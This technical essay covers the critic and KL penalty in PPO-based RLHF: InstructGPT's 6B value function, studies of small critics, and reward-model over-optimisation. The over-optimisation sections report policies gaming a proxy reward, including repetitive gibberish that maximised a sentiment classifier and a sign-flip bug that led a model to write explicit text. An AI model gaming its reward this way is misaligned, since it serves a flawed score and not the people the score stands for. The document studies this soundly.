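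Huang and colleagues support their claim with a lemma. It assumes that the value estimate derived from the reward model and the estimate from the frozen model are each within $\epsilon$ of $Q^\pi$, the true action value for the current policy. The two estimates then differ by at most $2\epsilon$, and the policy gradients they produce are also close. The mathematics is simple and correct, but the lemma assumes the point in dispute. The true values change as the policy learns, and the lemma gives no reason to expect a frozen model's estimates to stay near them.

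The design partly addresses this, because the value model also receives a sample of the policy's other responses, from which it might infer how capable the policy is and adjust its estimates. But Huang and colleagues describe the model elsewhere in the paper as policy-agnostic, so it isn't clear how much this input contributes.

Their results are nonetheless good. The table shows scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts.

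| | Before training | PPO | Frozen value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.4 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.3 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.6 | 19.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.6 | 36.3 | 39.2 |

The method also takes less memory and time, because only the policy needs gradients. For the 3-billion-parameter model, memory per GPU fell from 41.4 to 27.5 gigabytes and the time per step from 23 to 13 seconds. A frozen value model is evidently good enough for runs of this kind. They were short, and a KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, so the true values could not change much.

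In other experiments relevant to the claim of equivalence, Huang and colleagues trained a value model and a conventional reward model on the same data and tested both on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. For Llama 3 8B, the reward model scored higher on easy chat questions (95.5% against 88.3%), and the value model scored higher on hard ones (67.5% against 58.5%). The two training objectives therefore led to different judgements from the same data.

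They also report that the frozen model ranks pairs of held-out responses, written by other models, more accurately than PPO's critic does (68.1% against 60.6%). But reward models are trained to rank finished responses. PPO's critic is trained to predict the returns of one particular policy, and the experiment doesn't measure how well either model does that.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their value model can't adapt as the policy changes, and propose refreshing it periodically with new preference data. But it could keep up with the policy's changes without new human judgements, by training on fresh samples from the policy scored by a fixed reward model, as an ordinary PPO critic does.

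## The size of the value function: InstructGPT, 2022

A value function that starts as a copy of the reward model has to be the same size as the reward model. In the 2020 summarisation work, both were also the same size as the policy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) also started the value function as a copy of the reward model, but did not vary its size with the policy's. They trained GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to follow written instructions, and called the results InstructGPT. All three policies used the same reward model of 6 billion parameters and a value function of that size, so the value function was more than four times as large as the smallest policy and about a thirtieth the size of the largest.

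### One starting point, three critics

The earlier OpenAI papers trained each model for one kind of text, but InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed. In the reward model's data, 46% of prompts were requests for new text such as a story, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and only 4% were requests for a summary. A critic for such a policy has to estimate the expected score of both a half-written story and a half-written explanation of code.

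About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts to provide training data for the reward model. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. They then shifted the scores so that responses written by the contractors had a mean score of 0.

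The reward model and the value function both had the usual projection to a single number in place of GPT-3's final layer (the unembedding layer). The three runs started with the same value function, but each ended with a different one because values depend on the policy.

Each run used 256,000 episodes, in 500 batches of 512, with responses of up to about 1,000 tokens. PPO made one pass over each batch, compared with four passes over a million episodes in 2020. The value function therefore trained on about a sixteenth as many responses, counting repeats, which left less training to correct a poor initialization.

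The value function had its own learning rate, $9\times10^{-6}$ with the two smaller policies and $5\times10^{-6}$ with the largest. The reward model had also been trained at $9\times10^{-6}$. Ouyang and colleagues give no reason for using a lower rate with the largest policy, which had 175 billion parameters. They tried learning rates of $2.55\times10^{-6}$ and $3.74\times10^{-6}$ for that policy, so the value function's rate was about 2 or 1.3 times the policy's.

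Recent projects often use a much larger ratio of the critic's learning rate to the policy's. *T1* (2026), which trained agents to work in a computer terminal with PPO, used a full-size critic and a ratio of 15, on the grounds that fitting known returns is safer than improving a policy. Even a large critic can be useless if it learns too slowly. In exploratory runs with 27 billion parameters, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 lifted the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11, where a perfect critic has 1 and one that always predicts the average return has 0.

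### Why 6 billion parameters

Appendix C of the InstructGPT paper gives three reasons for the choice. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for a value function. They would also have greatly increased the computation PPO needed. Finally, using the same reward model and size of value function throughout made it easier to see the effect of the policy's size.

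The evidence that nothing was lost is weak. Ouyang and colleagues write that in "preliminary experiments" the 6-billion-parameter reward models were stable over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies, but they publish no curves or scores. They also don't separate the network's effect as a reward model from its effect as the starting point for the critic. A larger reward model might have supplied better scores while a critic copied from it started badly, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

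The argument from stability applies only to a critic that starts from a reward model. OpenAI could have started a large critic from the supervised model instead, though it would still have needed more compute than a small one. Zheng and colleagues later compared the two starting points and found little difference.

The third reason is sound for the reward model, since every policy is then trained toward the same objective, but it is weaker for the critic. If a 6-billion-parameter critic predicts returns well for a small policy but badly for a large one, using that size for both puts the large policy at a disadvantage. Later studies found that large policies gain less. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), the average improvement from a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. But the critic may not be the cause, because, as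 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out, a larger policy starts out better and has less to gain from the same reward model.

The evidence against small reward models is now better than the evidence against small critics. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters under one training recipe. The largest produced the best policy on Arena-Hard when scores were corrected for style, while training with the smallest mostly made the policy's answers longer. A developer can still pair a large reward model with a small critic if the critic is initialized from a different network.

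### The arithmetic

The reference model needs to grow with the policy, but the reward model and value function don't need to. The table gives the number of parameters, in billions, that PPO holds in memory and the number it trains. "Matched" means the reward model and value function are each as large as the policy.

| Policy | Held, 6B helpers | Trained, 6B helpers | Held, matched | Trained, matched |
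|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 175 | 362 | 181 | 700 | 350 |

InstructGPT used a 6B reward model and a 6B value function for policies of every size. For the 175B policy, this nearly halves both the number of parameters in training and the total across all loaded models, compared with using a reward model and value function as large as the policy. For the 1.3B policy, it almost triples both numbers, and the value function makes up 82% of the parameters in training. OpenAI accepted the increase for the smallest policy in exchange for the saving on the largest.

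Ouyang and colleagues used 16-bit weights with 32-bit master copies. If the gradients were also 16-bit, each trained parameter again takes about 16 bytes of memory and each frozen one takes 2. The 175-billion-parameter run needs about 3.3 terabytes with a small value function and reward model, or 6.3 terabytes if both are as large as the policy. These totals exclude activations and the running average of the weights that OpenAI kept.

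The saving in computation is similar. The unit is again one forward pass through the policy. The policy and the reference model together use five units per episode. A reward model and a critic as large as the policy would add one unit and four units respectively. With 6 billion parameters each, they add about 0.17 units in total, so their share of the computation falls from half to roughly 3%. The whole 175-billion-parameter run, including the pretraining mix described below, used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

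### Preferences and regressions

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses over GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

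Much of that improvement came from supervised training on demonstrations, which involved no critic. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model is more relevant. PPO clearly worked with a critic a thirtieth of the policy's size, but the paper contains no run with a larger critic for comparison.

PPO also made the models worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues tested them on public benchmarks with a few worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

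| | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The last column shows the effect of the remedy, which was to keep training the policy on ordinary text during PPO. The combined objective is

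$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $D$ is GPT-3's pretraining data and $\eta=27.8$. (The paper writes $\gamma$ for this coefficient, which here stands for the discount factor.) The first expectation is the usual score less the KL penalty. The second rewards the policy for giving high probability to real documents. For each minibatch, the program computed a PPO gradient and a pretraining gradient, multiplied the second by 27.8 and added them. It used eight pretraining examples for every episode, about 2 million in all, which doubled the training time.

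In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a pretraining loss coefficient of 20 or more reversed the declines in performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Raising the KL coefficient to 100 times its normal value did not reverse them, and it greatly reduced the reward. Adding pretraining data to the PPO updates hardly changed labellers' preferences.

InstructGPT's policy lost some of its abilities even though it shared no parameters with the value function. Using separate networks, as Stiennon and colleagues argued for, prevents the value function's updates from damaging the policy, but the policy's own updates can still damage it.

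Critic size may have contributed to the losses on other benchmarks. On SQuADv2, the PPO model scored 1.5 points above the supervised model at 1.3 billion parameters, 1.6 below it at 6 billion and 14 below it at 175 billion. Scores on DROP and French translation also fell by far the most at 175 billion, where the critic was smallest relative to the policy. Inaccurate advantages could push a policy in directions unrelated to the reward, some of which would harm other abilities. This is speculation, and the differences could also arise because OpenAI tested fewer learning rates at the largest size or because the PPO runs began from a slightly different supervised model than the one in the table.

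Later research suggests that reinforcement learning need not cause such losses. Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They found that reinforcement learning made the models forget less than supervised fine-tuning did, and traced the difference to training on the model's own samples. The largest InstructGPT model shows the opposite on three of the four benchmarks above. Researchers are still interested in mixing in other training signals, and *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) cites InstructGPT as an early example.

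### Can a small critic judge a large policy?

To predict the return, a critic has to estimate both how the reward model would score text and what the policy will write next. InstructGPT's critic was well suited to the first task because it was the same size as the reward model and started from its weights. A critic with 175 billion parameters would have used its extra capacity to imitate a smaller model.

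Predicting how the policy will continue a response is harder. A large policy may finish an answer well even when a smaller model would predict a poor result. The critic can account for this only by learning during training how often such answers turn out well. If it can't distinguish promising responses from hopeless ones, it will predict something close to their average value. How much harm this does depends on $\lambda$, which the InstructGPT paper doesn't include in its training details.

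Researchers began to test small critics systematically in 2025, mostly on mathematics problems where a program checks the answers. This test is harder in one respect, because the critic has no 6-billion-parameter reward model to imitate and has to learn which lines of reasoning lead to correct answers.

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could improve a policy with 8 billion, though by less than a full-size critic did. Averaging in a second small critic's estimates hardly helped at first. Both critics had started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, so they made nearly the same errors. Liu and colleagues then sampled several responses to each prompt and gave each critic a different half of them. Both critics still saw every prompt, but they learned from different responses,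 and their estimates began to differ.

A single critic with 1.7 billion parameters worked with the 8-billion-parameter policy but failed with the 14-billion-parameter one. With the larger policy, a single 4-billion-parameter critic succeeded, and so did a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter critics. Two 4-billion-parameter critics gave the best results, about 3 points above GRPO, which has no critic. Peak memory was about 20% lower than with a full-size critic, and each step took around 20 seconds less.

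The pair's success came partly from other changes to the training. In the runs with two critics, Liu and colleagues also ignored the advantages at the 20% of tokens where the critics agreed most closely, and changed how the method encouraged exploration. They used ordinary PPO for the single critics. Elsewhere the study shows that the two changes help on their own.

Two studies from 2026 compare critic sizes more directly. *HiPER* trains agents to play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as cooling a cup and putting it in a cabinet. *SPPO*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, trains models on mathematics. The table gives the share of ALFWorld tasks completed and the average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

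| Task | Policy | Critic of equal size | Smaller critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 7B | 97.4% | 96.1% (1.5B) |
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | 95.3% | 87.5% (0.5B) |
| Mathematics | 7B | 58.1% | 58.6% (1.5B) |

In ALFWorld, a critic of 1.5 billion parameters worked well enough with either policy, but one of 0.5 billion did not, even though it was closer in size to its policy. On chores that involved two objects, the agent with the smallest critic succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 91% for the agent with the larger one. The critic's absolute size seems to have mattered more here than its size relative to the policy. Liu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their 1.7-billion-parameter critic stopped working with a larger policy. However, they did not repeat their runs with many random seeds, and a larger policy may also produce solutions that are harder to judge.

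The mathematics result in the table comes from a much easier task. SPPO's critic takes only the prompt as input and estimates the chance that the policy will solve the problem. Every token in the response then receives the same advantage, the actual result minus that estimate. Estimating the difficulty of a question plausibly takes less capacity than judging an unfinished proof, which a critic of InstructGPT's type would have to do at every token. The smaller critic reduced memory use by 12.8%.

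Using a small critic is also less of a disadvantage if large critics predict poorly too. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success from partial solutions to mathematics problems. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of data for each size and repeated each experiment ten times. The average error was nearly the same at every size, and errors varied sharply between repetitions. They argue that some value functions need more step-by-step computation than a transformer of any size can do in a single pass. Their theory relies on specially constructed problems and may not apply to ordinary text, but critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving an estimate did improve with size.

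This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that larger critics steadily raised the policy's best score. The results may differ because Shan and colleagues fully trained every critic on a fixed policy. In a PPO run the policy keeps changing, and a larger network may need fewer examples to adjust. A larger critic also helped without PPO, when it chose a software agent's next action. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025), the agent solved 16.2% of problems without a critic, 21.0% with an 8-billion-parameter critic and 26.8% with a 70-billion-parameter one, although the settings had been tuned for the largest critic.

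In all of these experiments, the policy and the critic were closer in size than in InstructGPT's largest run. The policy was about 13 times the size of the critic in Liu and colleagues' most unequal successful pairing, compared with 29 times in OpenAI's run. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,200 training runs to find out when a critic is worth having, but they list the sizes of the policy and the critic among the things they did not study.

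## The KL penalty against the reference model, and how it changes what the value function predicts

Whatever its size, the critic in OpenAI's early papers had to predict more than the reward model's score. PPO maximised that score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the penalty was part of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues defined the modified reward as

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

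where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ (without a subscript) is the reference model. The log ratio compares the probabilities that the two models give to the whole response. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$, measured in nats. At a divergence of 6 nats, a typical response is about $e^6\approx400$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift: with $\beta=0.05$, each extra nat has to raise the score by at least 0.05 to be worthwhile.

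### Origins in music and dialogue

The penalty came from work on much smaller models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) fine-tuned recurrent networks that wrote melodies or strings of symbols describing molecules. A network trained only on real melodies produced tunes that wandered. Rules from music theory could correct this but could not capture everything that makes a tune pleasant, so Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the trained network and rewarded a second network for following the rules and staying close to the copy. People found the resulting melodies significantly more pleasing than those of the original network.

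They used relatives of Q-learning, an older family of methods, instead of PPO. Their value function nevertheless had the form that OpenAI's critics would later learn:

$$V^\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\frac{r_k}{c}+\log p(a_k\mid s_k)-\log\pi(a_k\mid s_k)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the frozen network and $c$ corresponds to $\beta$, which follows from multiplying every term by $c$. The value already included future divergence as well as future reward.

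*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots that learned from a fixed set of past conversations. Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of text that is rare in its data, and a chatbot that can't try such text during training never corrects the error. The penalty kept the policy close to text that the data covered. Its $\log p$ term rewards tokens that are likely under the frozen model, and its $-\log\pi$ term rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens (high entropy).

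The chatbot work used the penalty to keep unfamiliar text from distorting the value estimates. OpenAI's papers cite that work but use the penalty mainly to keep the reward model's scores reliable. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for it: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it is part of the task itself, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues repeated the first two reasons.

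### The best policy under the penalty

For a known reward, the policy that maximises the penalised score has a simple formula. Fix a prompt $x$ and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\rho)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

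$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof and notes that it is also the standard justification for variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one.

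So the best policy can still generate any response that the reference model can, but with the probabilities reweighted by score. One extra point of score multiplies a response's weight by $e^2\approx7.4$ if $\beta=0.5$, and by $e^{20}$, nearly half a billion, if $\beta=0.05$.

Suppose the reference model chooses evenly between two one-token replies, with scores of 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.5$.

| | Good reply | Bad reply |
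|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 |
| Probability, reference model | 50% | 50% |
| Probability, best policy | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Log ratio | 0.566 | −1.434 |
| Score minus penalty | 0.717 | 0.717 |

The best policy has an average score of 0.881, but the correct value before the reply is 0.717. The difference is $\beta$ times the divergence, or $0.5\times0.328$. Both replies have the same return, so both have an advantage of 0 and PPO does not change the policy further. Each token of a longer response also has an advantage of 0 under the best policy, because any gain in expected return from choosing the token, before the penalty is subtracted, equals the penalty for choosing it.

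Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single response with the highest score, even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. They acknowledge that one good answer may be enough in translation or summarisation, but argue that a full distribution also measures the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often poor.

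"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well as the penalised version. The Bayesian view describes the objective well, but PPO still has to approach the posterior through noisy gradients, and a good value function reduces that noise under either framing.

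Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not yet explain why, in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the average score rose during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A short calculation offers a partial explanation. If the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best policy for a given $\beta$ raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$, at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The explanation is only partial because a policy in the middle of training need not be the best one for any $\beta$.

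### A penalty at every token

The log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the penalty splits naturally into one charge per token. OpenAI's code gives each token the reward

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\rho(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and adds the reward model's score at the last token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes this as the usual arrangement. The value function becomes

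$$V^\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(x,y)\mid s_t\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\rho(a_k\mid s_k)}\,\Big|\,s_t\right].$$

With the KL penalty, the critic must predict both the final score and how far the policy will diverge from the reference model over the rest of the response. The prediction excludes penalties on tokens already generated, because those are fixed.

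In an example from Hugging Face's 2023 write-up of OpenAI's code, the prompt is "usually", the response is ", he would", and the policy has been updated once since it was identical to the reference model. The table uses $\beta=0.15$, the starting coefficient for the style tasks, and a final score of 0.4.

| | "," | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, reference model | 3.61% | 0.68% | 2.09% |
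| Probability, policy | 2.59% | 0.65% | 3.94% |
| Log ratio | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
| Reward | 0.0497 | 0.0064 | 0.3047 |
| Return | 0.3608 | 0.3111 | 0.3047 |

The last reward is $0.4-0.15\times0.6351=0.3047$. The first two tokens receive small bonuses because the policy gives them lower probability than the reference model does. Such bonuses are possible because the reward estimates the KL divergence from only the token the policy chose. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains, a true KL divergence compares the two models over every possible next token. The single-token estimates still average out to the true divergence, which is never negative because the policy more often chooses the tokens whose probability it has raised.

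Hugging Face's text leaves out the minus sign on the KL penalty. With a plus, the three rewards would be −0.0497, −0.0064 and 0.4953, and training would encourage the policy to drift away from the reference model. Hugging Face's reimplementation closely matched OpenAI's learning curves, so the error is almost certainly only in the text.

After one update, a value function that left out the penalty would overestimate the return at the first token by only 0.04, but the error would grow with training. At a divergence of 6 nats and $\beta=0.15$, the penalty averages 0.9 points per response, almost one standard deviation of the normalised scores. If the divergence is spread evenly over 24 tokens, the remaining penalty falls from 0.9 before the first token to about 0.04 before the last.

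A critic can learn the average decline from a token's position. Predicting which texts will lead to more divergence is harder, because the critic receives neither model's probabilities as input. A value head on the policy at least has access to the hidden state from which the policy computes its probabilities, while a separate network has to infer them from the text. Initializing the critic from the reward model doesn't help it predict divergence, since the reward model was trained without a KL penalty. The critic can learn to do so gradually, though, because all the log ratios are zero when PPO begins.

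A token's own KL penalty enters its advantage at full weight, but the score arrives only at the end of the response. With $\lambda=0.95$, only 9% of the score directly reaches the first token of a 48-token summary, and a good critic's predictions supply the rest. If the critic has learned nothing, the first token's own penalty counts about eleven times as much relative to the score as $\beta$ implies. A poor critic can therefore make PPO too conservative at the start of a response.

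Applying the KL penalty to every token also penalises some changes in behaviour more than others. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), which analyses how reasoning models learn to check their own work, separates writing a passage from deciding what to do next. Under a per-token penalty, the total penalty for changing how the model writes a passage is proportional to the passage's length, while the penalty for changing a decision doesn't grow with length. In theory, the penalty therefore limits changes to the model's writing more than changes to its decisions.

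### The size of the coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after each batch:

$$e_t=\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\rho)-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

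The target KL divergence was 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 nats for sentiment. Hugging Face's reproduction used 6 for both. With a target of 6, a divergence of 6.6 raises $\beta$ by 1%. The clip limits changes to 2% per batch, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 batches. That rate is fast enough for a run of 1,950 batches, but too slow to stop a sudden jump like the one in the reproduction with GPT-2 XL.

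The controller makes the critic's task harder because it changes the size of the penalties while the critic is learning to predict them. A fixed coefficient avoids this and defines a fixed best policy, but it doesn't determine how far a particular run will drift from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used fixed coefficients for summarisation, as did the later OpenAI papers, including the one on WebGPT, a 2021 model that answered questions by browsing the web. *Baichuan 2* (2023), a report on a pair of Chinese open models, describes lowering the coefficient on a schedule instead.

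| Work | Task | β |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Style | Adaptive |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | News summaries | 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Reddit summaries | 0.03 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Reddit summaries | 0.05 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | Book summaries | 0.02 |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Answers from web pages | 0.02 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Following instructions | 0.02 |
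| Anthropic, 2022 | Dialogue | 0.001 |
| Baichuan 2, 2023 | Dialogue | 0.2, falling to 0.005 |

These numbers are only roughly comparable. The best policy depends on $r/\beta$, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the coefficient. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their scores to a variance of 1, but Stiennon and colleagues only shifted theirs to give the human-written summaries a mean score of 0. Response length matters too, because the penalty adds up over tokens and the score doesn't. Anthropic tried various settings and chose a coefficient a twentieth of InstructGPT's, but this didn't necessarily let its policy drift twenty times as far from the reference model.

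With a smaller coefficient, the score makes up more of what the critic has to predict. At a divergence of 10 nats, the penalty averages 0.2 points per response with $\beta=0.02$ and 0.01 with $\beta=0.001$.

### Over-optimisation

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without a penalty to maximise the output of a sentiment classifier. They printed its continuations of three different prompts, and all three were the same: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score was around 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance that the text is positive.

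They also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, and the output was still gibberish, though a little more varied ("Love this ride instantly tightly"). In the chatbot paper's terms, this kept the reward for variety but removed the reward for tokens that are likely under the frozen model, so rewarding variety alone was evidently not enough to keep the text coherent.

The KL penalty keeps text close to the reference model's whether the reward is good or bad. In one training run, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still had an incentive to write natural language while it was trained towards the lowest possible scores. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else,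 in fluent English.

The reward model only approximates human judgement, so even fluent text can become worse as its score rises. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training policies with different values of $\beta$ against an early version of their reward model, then having labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. With light optimisation, people preferred the policies' summaries more often. As the policies drifted further, people liked their summaries less even though the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. The paper includes samples from a policy that had drifted 250 nats.

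In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied the effect without paying for human labels. They replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained policies with PPO on a proxy's scores and used the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality.

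The gold score rose and then fell. As a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, it followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-b\log d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $b$ fitted to the data. (The paper writes $\beta$ for the second constant, which has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/b-1}$, where the gold score is $b\,d$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $\alpha$, so the policy could drift further before quality declined, and the peak was higher. Making the policy larger did not move the peak much: policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached it at almost the same divergence.

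*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that it raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but did not change the gold score. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would have. They therefore set the penalty coefficient to 0 in all their other experiments.

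This is consistent with the 2019 samples, because Ziegler and colleagues let the policy drift without limit, and either a penalty or early stopping could have prevented the gibberish. If the two are equivalent, early stopping has the advantage that the critic only has to predict the score. But somebody has to decide when to stop, and the proxy score is no guide because it keeps rising.

The finding is also tentative, because Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with only one size of policy and reward model, and they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that PPO limits how far each batch can move the policy, which slows the drift from the starting model even when $\beta=0$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats early stopping as an implicit form of the penalty, but doubts that the exact Bayesian result of Korbak and colleagues applies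 to early stopping.

### A KL term in the loss

Developers can also add the divergence to the policy's loss and leave the reward unchanged. Lambert contrasts PPO, which traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, with GRPO, which has no critic and adds $\beta$ times a KL estimate to the loss. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) still presents this term as part of the standard GRPO update. Methods with a critic can put the penalty in the loss too, as DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow did. Their value functions therefore had to predict only the score.

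Whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss determines which tokens are penalized for divergence from the reference model. Suppose a token leads into a passage where the policy and the reference model differ strongly. If the penalty is in the reward, that later divergence lowers the token's return, so PPO makes the token less likely. If the penalty is in the loss, each position's term changes only the probabilities at that position, so the later divergence doesn't make the earlier token less likely.

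A KL penalty in the reward is part of the advantage, so when PPO's clip stops the policy loss from affecting the update, it stops the penalty too. GRPO's KL term is outside the clip, so it still applies. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt, but does not divide the KL term. In units of the original reward, the KL coefficient is therefore $\beta$ times that standard deviation, so the penalty is weaker for prompts whose responses get similar rewards.

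Programs usually estimate the divergence differently in the two cases. *AutoRule* (2025) gives the formulas in the OpenRLHF library, which uses the plain log ratio for PPO and the following two estimates for PPO and GRPO respectively:

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\rho},\qquad k_3=\frac{\rho}{\pi}-1+\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

The plain log ratio and $k_3$ have the same average over the policy's samples, but $k_3$ is never negative. For the three tokens of ", he would", $k_3$ is 0.0616, 0.0009 and 0.1650, which add up to 0.2275. The plain log ratios for the same tokens add up to 0.2610.

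Having the right average doesn't guarantee the right gradient. For a single token, the gradient of the average estimate $k$ has two parts:

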